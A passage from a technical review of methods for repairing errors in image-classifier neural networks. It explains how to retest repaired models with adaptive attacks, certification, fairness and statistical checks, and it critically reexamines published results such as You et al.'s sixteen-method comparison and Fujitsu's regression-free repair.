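| PRDNN | 100% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 91.5% | 96.5% | 62.0% |

Even unseen adversarial inputs are a weak test of a repaired model if nobody searched for them against the repaired weights. PRDNN looks fairly robust in the second column. When Chi and colleagues gave it 1,000 digits to repair, its figure in that column rose to 90.3%, but the network still failed on every digit under a new attack.

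The tester should repeat the search with several random seeds and count an image as vulnerable if any run succeeds. If a swarm has a 30% chance of finding an existing error in one run, ten independent runs have more than a 97% chance of finding it at least once. Some runs can start from the old adversarial inputs, which may need only a small adjustment to fool the repaired model.

Raising the number of queries shows whether the search stopped too early, so the tester should keep raising it until the success rate levels off. The tester should also raise the perturbation budget to check that the attack works at all. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attack turn any image into any other, so it should succeed on nearly every image. If it doesn't, the attack or its settings are probably faulty.

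The new attacks should include both a gradient attack with many restarts and a gradient-free search, in case the repair has caused gradient masking. The tester should also run all of them on the original network with the same settings. Otherwise the tester cannot tell how much of the repaired network's resistance comes from the repair.

A suitable definition of success for these attacks is:

attack success rate = inputs that the repaired network gets right until the attack alters them / inputs that the repaired network gets right

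If an attack changes 3,620 of the 9,050 correct answers in the earlier example, its success rate is 40%. Dividing by all 10,000 inputs would give 36.2%, and also counting the 950 inputs that the network already got wrong would give 45.7%. You et al. print the formula that divides by all inputs. Under that formula, the rate could never exceed the network's accuracy, but they report ImageNet rates between 80% and 85% for networks with an accuracy of about 72%. If 85% is a share of the correct answers, the network still classifies about 11% of all images correctly after the attack. If it includes images that the network already got wrong, the network still classifies 15% correctly.

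Even with a consistent denominator, the attack success rate can fall when the network gets worse. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs correctly, and an attack succeeds on 60% of those, leaving 3,600 correct. After a bad repair, the network might classify only 4,000 correctly, and the same attack might succeed on 40% of them, leaving 2,400. The tester should therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs still classified correctly under attack, which falls from 36% to 24% in this case.

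The totals also leave out what kinds of errors the attack finds. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan sort errors into a confusion matrix, a table of right answers against predicted ones. They count the errors and the different pairs of right and predicted classes among them. With ten classes, there are 90 possible pairs. Comparing the matrices before and after a repair could show, for example, that attacks no longer make the model label cats as dogs but now make it label dogs as cats.

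Downing and Bultan also discard any altered image that lies within the perturbation budget of two labelled images from different classes, because its correct label is uncertain. This precaution is useful when testing with large budgets. Their method samples randomly at the edge of the budget instead of searching, so it is better for surveying the types of error than for showing that there are no errors.

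### Adapting the attack to the repair

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testers to start from a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For a repaired image classifier, the threat model could describe an attacker who wants any wrong label, knows exactly how the repair works and has an L∞ budget of 8/255. Without a threat model, testers can't tell which results would disprove a claim of robustness. An attack that exceeds the stated budget doesn't disprove the claim, though it may be informative.

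Within this threat model, the attack should be adaptive, meaning that the tester designs it to defeat the particular defence. Existing attacks and their default settings come from work on earlier defences, so they may fail against a new one even when the model isn't robust. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

A repaired model may withstand one adaptive attack and still fail against a better-designed one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen, using known techniques and simpler attacks than the developers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence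 without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A standard collection such as AutoAttack is therefore a sensible minimum for retesting, but it can't replace an attack designed for the repair.

Several techniques from Tramèr and colleagues' study of defences also apply to repairs. One is to alter an image so that it produces the same activity inside the network as a photograph from another class. This suits repairs like Arachne's, which change only the last layer. If the activity before that layer matches that of a dog photograph, the last layer receives the same input for both images and must give both the same label, whatever its new weights are. An exact match may be impossible within the budget, but a close one may be enough.

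An adaptive attack on PatchPro should include the step that chooses the patches and look for altered images that receive the wrong ones. The decision to apply a patch is yes-or-no, so it has no useful gradient. The tester can use the real decision to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, or use a population-based search, which needs no gradient.

The fitness function also has to match the claim being tested. Tramèr and colleagues found attacks whose loss measured success so poorly that even a perfect optimiser could have failed. A retest could have the same problem if its search rewards only the label from the original attack, such as "airplane" in SHARPEN's tests, and misses another wrong label that is easy to produce.

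### What a failed search leaves open

To show that a network is robust, a tester must show that no attack works, but can try only some attacks. Random testing is especially weak evidence when failures are rare. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion cases, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A directed search can do much better, but if it finds nothing, the tester still can't calculate the probability that an error exists.

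Certification can settle the question for a particular image and budget. As in PatchPro's training, a verifier calculates a limit that holds for every allowed perturbation, here the lowest value the margin could take.

Take a network with one input, x, whose value is 0.5 and which an attacker can change by up to 0.1. It has two neurons:

a = ReLU(2x − 0.6)

b = ReLU(x − 0.2)

margin = a − b + 0.15

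As x ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, a ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and b from 0.2 to 0.4. The simplest verifier combines the lowest a with the highest b and gets a lower limit of 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.15 = −0.05. This result is inconclusive, because a and b can't take those values for the same x. Splitting the range in half gives a lower limit of 0.05 for x from 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.15 for x from 0.5 to 0.6. Both are positive, so the label is safe over the whole range.

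DeepPoly, the verifier in PatchPro, avoids some of this looseness by expressing its limits in terms of the original input. In the example, both neurons stay active, so the margin simplifies to x − 0.25, with a minimum of 0.15. In larger networks, where some neurons switch on or off within the range, DeepPoly has to approximate. Chi and colleagues note that its precision declines considerably over many layers.

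Testers should use certification and attacks together, because a verifier can fail to prove that the network is robust around an image even when no adversarial input exists there. Suppose the network misclassifies 300 of 1,000 test images, either unmodified or after an attack, and a verifier proves that it is right throughout the neighbourhoods of 550 others. The remaining 150 are undecided, so robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can raise the lower bound.

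A robustness certificate covers only the images, norm and perturbation budget used in the calculation. It does not cover fog or rotation unless the verifier includes them, and it is no longer valid once engineers change the weights again.

### Other corruptions and groups

The tester should measure accuracy separately for each kind of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, and at several strengths. An average could hide the harm done by a repair that raises accuracy in fog but lowers it equally under blur. The test set should include corruptions that were not used in the repair, because nobody has yet checked whether the repair made the model worse on them.

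Groups of people need separate counts for the same reason. In the earlier example, 60 of the 150 regressions might come from a group with only 500 test images. If the original network got 450 of those images right and the repair fixed none of the other 50, the group's accuracy would drop from 90% to 78% while overall accuracy rose.

For yes-or-no decisions, You et al. use the average absolute odds difference, which is the average of the gap between two groups' true positive rates and the gap between their false positive rates. If one group has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the other has 80% and 14%, the gaps are 10 and 4 points, and their average is 7 points. As in CARE's fairness tests, a model that gives everyone the same answer gets a perfect score, in this case 0, so the tester should also report accuracy.

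### Repeated runs and uncertainty

Most repair methods involve chance, so the tester should repeat the repair with different seeds and report the spread as well as the average. You et al. ran each method three times, and HybridRepair's repair rate on MNIST averaged 27.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends from roughly 17% to 38%.

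The choice of test images adds a separate uncertainty. Because both networks see the same images, only the images whose outcome changed matter much:

standard error of the change in accuracy ≈ √(errors fixed + correct answers broken) / all test inputs

With 200 repairs and 150 regressions among 10,000 inputs, the gain is 0.5 points and its standard error is √350 / 10,000, or 0.19 points. The 95% interval is about 0.1 to 0.9 points, so the improvement is probably real. With 20 repairs and 15 regressions among 1,000 inputs, the gain is the same, but the interval is −0.7 to 1.7 points, so the repair may have made the network worse.

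Averages over several runs show how the repair method performs, but engineers will release only one of the resulting networks. They should choose that network using the validation set, then run every check on it, including the new attacks.

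## What side effects have been measured in repaired models?

Researchers who introduce a repair method usually test it on networks and data they chose themselves, and many report only accuracy and the number of errors corrected. In an interview study cited by You and colleagues, practitioners said they did not use these methods because they doubted results from inconsistent tests and feared that a repair would damage other properties of the model. In a paper presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2026, You and colleagues ran the same tests on sixteen methods and measured several of those properties.

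### Sixteen methods on five data sets

Of the 36 methods that You and colleagues collected, they dropped 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them, and one because it was too old. Of the remaining 16, six retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two change particular layers, and eight adjust selected neurons or weights. All 16 started from the same kinds of trained network, used the same split of the data, and ran three times on each data set.

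| Data set | Network | Accuracy before repair | Test images | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet-5 | 97.90% | 5,000 | 105 |
| UTKFace (faces, two classes) | FaceNet | 90.33% | 1,976 | 191 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 86.22% | 5,000 | 689 |
| CIFAR-10S (part colour, part grey) | ResNet18 | 65.54% | 10,000 | 3,446 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 71.70% | 25,000 | 7,075 |

Sixteen methods and five data sets make 80 combinations, but only 63 produced a usable result. In ten cases the method did not suit the network or the data, and in two it failed while running. In the other five it reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and You and colleagues marked the network as corrupted. The table gives the averages over the 63 usable cases.

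| Part of the model changed | Usable cases | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 25 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Selected neurons | 32 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Selected layers | 6 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

Whole-model methods repair about twice as many errors as the others, and their negative flip rate is only slightly higher than that of the neuron-level methods. But the averages exclude the five corrupted networks, all of which came from whole-model methods. A network that loses 10% of its accuracy must get wrong at least 10% of the inputs it used to get right. Including these five networks would therefore raise the negative flip rate for whole-model methods from 1.94% to at least 2.9%.

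The averages also count every case equally, regardless of how many errors it involves. Apricot, which trains 20 smaller models on parts of the data and uses them to decide how to adjust the weights, repaired 74% of the errors on MNIST, or about 78 images. Without this case, the average repair rate for whole-model methods drops from 14.8% to about 12.4%. The layer-level averages come from two methods, and a single result on UTKFace accounts for more than half of the average negative flip rate at that level.

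### Accuracy can hide the damage

Only 11 of the 63 cases repaired more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods. Some repairs that meet this standard still break many correct predictions. Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections are easier to make, repaired 36.49% of the errors on CIFAR-10S and raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. It corrected the predictions for about 1,257 images and broke those for about 1,245. A user who looked only at accuracy would see almost no difference, although predictions had changed for about a quarter of the test set.

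HUDD groups failures by the network's internal activity, picks typical ones and retrains on similar images. On CIFAR-10S it raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, one of the largest gains in the study. But it also turned 6.59% of all answers from right to wrong, made attacks 8.65% more successful and widened the fairness gap by 7%, side effects that the accuracy figure alone would not show.

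Only three methods, FSGMix, GenMuNN and VERE, never reduced accuracy. This is more impressive for FSGMix, which fine-tunes the network on training images altered to resemble a few known failures, than for the other two. GenMuNN, which mutates weights with a genetic algorithm, repaired nothing on four of the five data sets. VERE, which uses a verifier to choose and limit its changes, ran only on CIFAR-10, where it repaired 0.53% of the errors.

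### How the search-based methods did

Search-based repair looks weak in these tests. The next table covers the three sets of object photographs. It shows the later version of Arachne, which uses differential evolution, while CARE and NeuRecover use particle swarms. A plus sign in the attack-success column means that attacks succeeded at a higher rate after the repair than before it.

| Data set | Method | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Attack success | Time |
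|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 86.21% | 5.42% | 0.75% | +4.95% | 19 min |
| CIFAR-10 | CARE | 86.03% | 1.16% | 0.35% | −0.89% | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 | NeuRecover | 85.80% | 6.87% | 1.37% | −4.17% | 6 h 27 min |
| CIFAR-10 | GenMuNN | 86.22% | 0% | 0% | +0.40% | 38 h 50 min |
| CIFAR-10S | Arachne | 65.39% | 4.29% | 1.63% | +2.46% | 1 min |
| CIFAR-10S | CARE | 65.54% | 0.11% | 0.04% | −0.42% | 12 min |
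| CIFAR-10S | GenMuNN | 65.54% | 0% | 0% | +2.75% | 52 h 17 min |
| ImageNet | Arachne | 71.68% | 0.34% | 0.11% | +1.08% | 7 h 41 min |
| ImageNet | CARE | 71.70% | under 0.1% | 0.00% | +0.47% | 65 h 6 min |
| ImageNet | GenMuNN | 71.70% | 0% | 0% | −0.36% | 2 h 25 min |

NeuRecover has no results for the last two data sets. On CIFAR-10S, successive versions of the network differed too little for it to find the responsible neurons, and the ImageNet network's training history was unavailable. DISTRREP, another search-based method, prioritizes errors in chosen classes, such as vehicles, so its results are harder to compare. It broke 0.75%, 2.97% and 1.32% of answers on the three data sets.

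The two rates have different denominators, so image counts are easier to compare. On CIFAR-10, Arachne fixed about 37 images and broke about as many. NeuRecover fixed 47 and broke 68, and CARE fixed 8 and broke 17. On ImageNet, Arachne took nearly eight hours to fix about 24 of 7,075 errors, and broke slightly more than it fixed.

Arachne has a low rate of regressions, but not quite as low as You and colleagues state. They give its average negative flip rate as 0.48%, but the five values in their table (0.41%, 0.17%, 0.75%, 1.63% and 0.11%) average 0.61%. The 0.48% matches the average for DeepRepair, so it may be a copying error.

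You et al. conclude that current methods suit small models better, and Arachne's repair rate falls from 12.70% on MNIST to 0.34% on ImageNet. But the two tests differ in more than network size. ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten, for example, and its network was pretrained elsewhere. A fair test of the effect of size would repair small and large networks trained on the same images.

The comparison also lacks a random baseline, which would show whether the search contributes anything. A baseline matters because random search did about as well as specialised tools, and sometimes better, in *Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023). That study tested tools that correct a network's design and training settings instead of its weights, and counted a fault as fixed only if the improvement was statistically significant over several runs. Neither random search nor the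 specialised tools worked well on the larger models.

### Does repair make a network easier to attack?

The success rate of attacks on models repaired by Arachne rose on all five data sets, including by 3.29% on MNIST and 1.47% on UTKFace. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five rising. But the rises are small, and other results in the same study suggest that changes of this size may be noise. For example, GenMuNN fixed and broke nothing on CIFAR-10S, yet its attack success rate rose by 2.75%, more than Arachne's.

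Comparing final attack success rates between methods can mislead, because the starting rates also differ. Attacks on the unrepaired CIFAR-10S network succeeded about 73% of the time in Arachne's test and 79% in CARE's, as calculated from the published changes. You et al. had to convert some models from one software library to another, which may explain part of the difference. After repair, the rate was 75.10% for Arachne and 78.67% for CARE, so Arachne made its network less robust and CARE made its network very slightly more robust, even though Arachne's final rate is lower. CARE's changes are at most about 1% on every data set, so there is no good evidence that it affected robustness at all.

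Some methods had much larger effects. INNER repaired 21.9% of the MNIST errors but raised the attack success rate from about 81% to 99.7%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered attack success by 11.4%. I-REPAIR, the gradient-based method that earlier comparisons call IR, lowered attack success by 21.8% on CIFAR-10 but broke 7.36% of all answers.

Apricot and Editable Training appear to do best. In the paper's table, the attack success rates on MNIST are 23.17% for Apricot and 15.93% for Editable Training, which are relative reductions of about 70% and 80%. The paper's text wrongly gives the attack success rate for both as nearly 70%. Apricot improved robustness on MNIST by 69.87%, not by 73.97% as the text states, which is its repair rate.

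There are good reasons to doubt the recommendation to use Editable Training and Apricot where robustness matters, such as in autonomous driving. Editable Training corrupted three of the five networks, so the claim that it never reduces robustness is based on the other two. Apricot corrupted the ImageNet network and raised attack success on UTKFace to 91.53%. Both methods are also slow. Apricot took 227 hours on CIFAR-10, and Editable Training took 323 hours on CIFAR-10S.

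You et al. also do not name the attack that the networks resisted. They say they used Foolbox, a software library with many attacks, and give perturbation budgets of 0.15 for MNIST, 0.07 for UTKFace, 0.031 for CIFAR-10, 0.035 for CIFAR-10S and 0.007 for ImageNet. If the attack used gradients, gradient masking could explain a large drop in its success. Neither Apricot nor Editable Training trains on adversarial inputs, so reductions of 70% to 80% are surprising enough to need checking with a gradient-free search.

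### Fairness

You et al. measured fairness between racial groups on UTKFace and between colour and greyscale images on CIFAR-10S. They conclude that repair generally has little effect on fairness. The one clear exception was 3M-DNN, a layer-level method that searches for small changes with the help of a verifier, which widened the gap on UTKFace by 44%.

This is a large relative increase in a small gap, which grew from 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. HUDD's 7% increase on CIFAR-10S was larger in absolute terms, from 31.9 to 34.1 points. INNER narrowed both gaps the most, by 34% on UTKFace (0.7 points) and 8% on CIFAR-10S (2.6 points). A tester should report the gap as well as the relative change.

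The paper advises against using DISTRREP for tasks like UTKFace where fairness matters, but DISTRREP seems to be the wrong method to name, and the warning fits 3M-DNN instead. DISTRREP did not run on UTKFace, and it slightly improved fairness on CIFAR-10S.

### Measured effects and suggested causes

You et al. explain most of their findings, usually hedging with "likely" or "might". They suggest that whole-model methods keep accuracy high because adjusting every weight preserves the way neurons work together, whereas changing only a few neurons disrupts it. They attribute the robustness gains of Apricot and Editable Training to good use of white-box information. They suspect that HUDD and Arachne reduced robustness because relying on a few failures led to overfitting.

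The study did not test any of these explanations, and some fit the results badly. Arachne and HUDD both did poorly on robustness, even though Arachne uses white-box information (gradients) to choose weights and the paper classes HUDD as a white-box method too. The overfitting explanation would be easy to check by repairing the same network with 10, 100 and 1,000 failures and attacking it after each repair.

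The best-supported pattern is that larger changes bring more repairs and more regressions. The gentler methods in the study, such as DeepRepair, break few answers, while I-REPAIR has an average negative flip rate of 4.05% and Apricot 2.25%. Results on transformers, a different type of network, show the same pattern. In *RepTran* (2026), the search-based method RepTran had the highest repair rate in all 18 cases, and Arachne came second in 17, but RepTran also broke significantly more correct answers. Only Arachne did better than another method on both measures. It repaired more errors and broke fewer correct answers than a random choice of the same number of weights, but the difference in broken answers was not statistically significant.

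The trade-off may be weaker when a network's faults are narrow and clearly defined. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) had a language model edit the weights of networks with planted flaws. The model removed all 16 flaws it had detected, and in 14 cases tests found no correct decisions that the repair had broken. The other two repairs broke 2 and 18 decisions. A larger search, with about 20 million further requests for each repair, found no broken decisions in 12 cases and one each in two others. A check on this scale isn't feasible for image classifiers, because nobody can label 20 million new photographs for each repair.

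### A repair without regressions at Fujitsu

Some customers want a repair to cause no regressions, as they would with a fix to ordinary software. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Fujitsu to achieve this. The network sorted car pictures into seven classes, and the company had collected 10,186 images for security applications.

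NeuRecoverLite is a simpler version of NeuRecover, built because nobody had kept the training history that NeuRecover needs. It picks weights that strongly affect the failures but not the successes, then adjusts them with a particle swarm. Half of the particles start from the original weights, which helps the swarm stay close to the old behaviour. An optional rule gives a candidate a fitness of zero if it breaks any of the sampled successes.

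They tried 66 combinations of settings by hand and ran each ten times. There were three targets:

| Repair target | Overall accuracy maintained | No regressions in the target group |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | Yes | No |
| Front and back views | Yes | Yes |
| Front and back views, after a shift in the data | Yes | Yes |

When the researchers required no regressions on either the training or the test data, the number of repaired images was very small, "e.g., 0 or 1". Some settings left the weights almost unchanged, which makes regressions easy to avoid. The definition of success covers only images in the group being repaired. For the other images, only the overall accuracy had to hold.

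Nakagawa and colleagues report the cases with the fewest regressions on the test data, so the test set seems to have helped select the successful settings. If every setting broke three test images on average, with the number varying randomly from run to run, a single run would have about a 5% chance of breaking none. With one run for each of 66 settings, the chance of at least one run breaking none would be about 97%, even though every setting would cause regressions on average.

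A setting that only sometimes avoids regressions has almost no chance of producing ten clean runs in a row, so the ten repetitions protect against a lucky result if all ten were clean. Nakagawa and colleagues say that they examined averages over the ten runs, which makes pure luck unlikely. But all ten runs used the same test images, and a setting chosen because it spares those images may still break others. The result shows that a repair without regressions is possible on a known set of images. They would have to test the chosen settings on new images to show that this holds more widely.

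As in NeuRecover, a weight α controls the trade-off. Here it multiplies the share of successes kept, and raising it from 4 to 6 reduced both regressions and repairs. (The fitness function also has terms for the loss. As printed, they reward a higher loss after the repair, which contradicts the description, so the fraction is probably upside down.)

Somewhat unexpectedly, the repaired models had more regressions with a sample of 1,000 successes than with one of 500. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that each regression lowers the fitness by half as much in the larger sample. With α = 6, one broken image lowers it by 0.012 in a sample of 500 and by 0.006 in a sample of 1,000. However, the larger sample should also contain about twice as many of the images that a candidate breaks, so the total penalty should stay about the same. The comparison involves only one pair of settings, and chance may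 explain the difference.

### DeepProv: robustness against one attack or many

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) aims to make networks more robust, so the side effects to look for are lower accuracy on clean inputs and weakness against other attacks. It changes the outputs of neurons while the network is running and leaves the weights unchanged. The tool records which neurons are active on clean inputs and which are active on adversarial ones. It then switches off neurons that are active only on adversarial inputs, and moves the outputs of other suspicious neurons towards values typical of clean inputs. It keeps an intervention if the gain in accuracy on adversarial inputs exceeds the loss on clean ones.

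They report that repairing a single layer raises accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. But the gains they list for individual attacks, with all layers repaired, average only about 43 percentage points, or about 37 if the simpler of their two CIFAR-10 networks is included. These gains are still large, but they depend heavily on which attack guided the repair. The next table shows the accuracy of an MNIST network on clean digits and under five attacks. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and SPSA estimates the gradient from scores.

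| Attack used for the repair | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | APGD | Square Attack | Clean digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.9% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 40.6% | 38.4% | 97.7% |
| FGSM | 73.1% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 97.1% |
| SPSA | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 95.9% |
| APGD | 9.2% | 6.2% | 9.7% | 62.8% | 56.7% | 97.5% |
| Square Attack | 9.0% | 5.9% | 10.5% | 61.7% | 58.3% | 97.6% |

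A repair based on FGSM or SPSA works well against FGSM, PGD and SPSA, but one based on APGD or Square Attack barely helps against those three. The SPSA repair also makes the network weaker against APGD and Square Attack, with accuracy under APGD falling from 40.6% to 25.2%. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the transfer between attacks as partial but don't discuss these losses in their summary of it.

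The grouping may have more to do with the size of the perturbations than with the attacks. Before the repair, the network got 3.5% of digits right under PGD and 40.6% under APGD, although APGD is designed to be the stronger attack. A smaller perturbation budget for APGD could explain this, but Ben Hmida and colleagues say only that every budget was at most 0.3, so it is hard to tell whether the budgets differed.

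A real attacker would choose whichever attack works best. After the FGSM repair, the network's accuracy against the best of these five attacks is 40.5%, up from 3.5%. The 40.5% may be too high, because the paper describes measuring accuracy on adversarial inputs crafted with each attack, apparently without crafting new ones after the repair. The improvement would be worthwhile if the attacks had targeted the repaired network.

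Repair lowers accuracy on clean inputs slightly for MNIST and more for the CIFAR-10 ResNet18. Ben Hmida and colleagues report a loss of 1% to 2% for the ResNet18, but their table shows accuracy falling from 87.94% to between 84.46% and 86.04%, a loss of 1.9 to 3.5 points. They had already limited the loss on this network by adding a detector that applies the repair only to inputs that look adversarial. An adaptive attack would also have to try to fool the detector.

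They also combined DeepProv with an existing form of adversarial training. On ResNet18, the combination classified 55.7% of images correctly under FGSM, which was better than adversarial training alone (34.7%) but worse than DeepProv alone (64.7%).

### Letting the old and new networks vote

Engineers can reduce regressions without changing the repair by keeping the original network and combining its answers with those of the repaired one. You et al. tried five ways to do this. Soft voting averages the two networks' probabilities. Hard voting uses the label both networks choose or, if they disagree, the label from the more confident network. The other three methods also estimate how reliable each network is. One measures how much a network's answers vary when the input contains noise, another measures how much they vary when some neurons are switched off at random, and the third uses labelled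 data to correct overconfident probabilities.

Consider a network that separates horses from dogs. The table gives each network's probability for "dog" and the result of soft voting.

| Right answer | Original | Repaired | Average | Final label | Effect of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Horse | Prevents a regression |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.63 | Dog | Keeps a repair |
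| Dog | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Horse | Cancels a repair |

Each network gives the same output in the first row as in the last, so no voting rule could prevent the regression in one row and keep the repair in the other. Voting helps only to the extent that the original network is less confident when it is wrong. It does little against confident errors, which many adversarial inputs cause.

You et al. tested the five rules on five repaired networks, one from each data set, and found similar trends. They present the results for the UTKFace network repaired with Apricot. On this network, all five rules reduced regressions, the fairness gap and the attack success rate compared with repair alone, and accuracy stayed relatively high.

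This example cannot show whether soft or hard voting is better, because both rules give the same label for every image. With two networks, every disagreement is a tie, and hard voting then follows the more confident network. UTKFace has two classes, so averaging the probabilities also favours the more confident network. With more classes, the two rules could give different labels.

Voting also roughly doubles the computation, because both networks must run on every input. A vote that always chose the original network's output would cause no regressions but would also undo every repair, so engineers need to check how many repairs remain after voting. You et al. describe these methods as treating symptoms rather than causes.

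You et al. also suggest combining networks repaired by different methods, but leave this for future work. HybridRepair and Apricot corrected largely different errors, so a confidence-weighted vote between their networks might keep more repairs than either method achieves alone.
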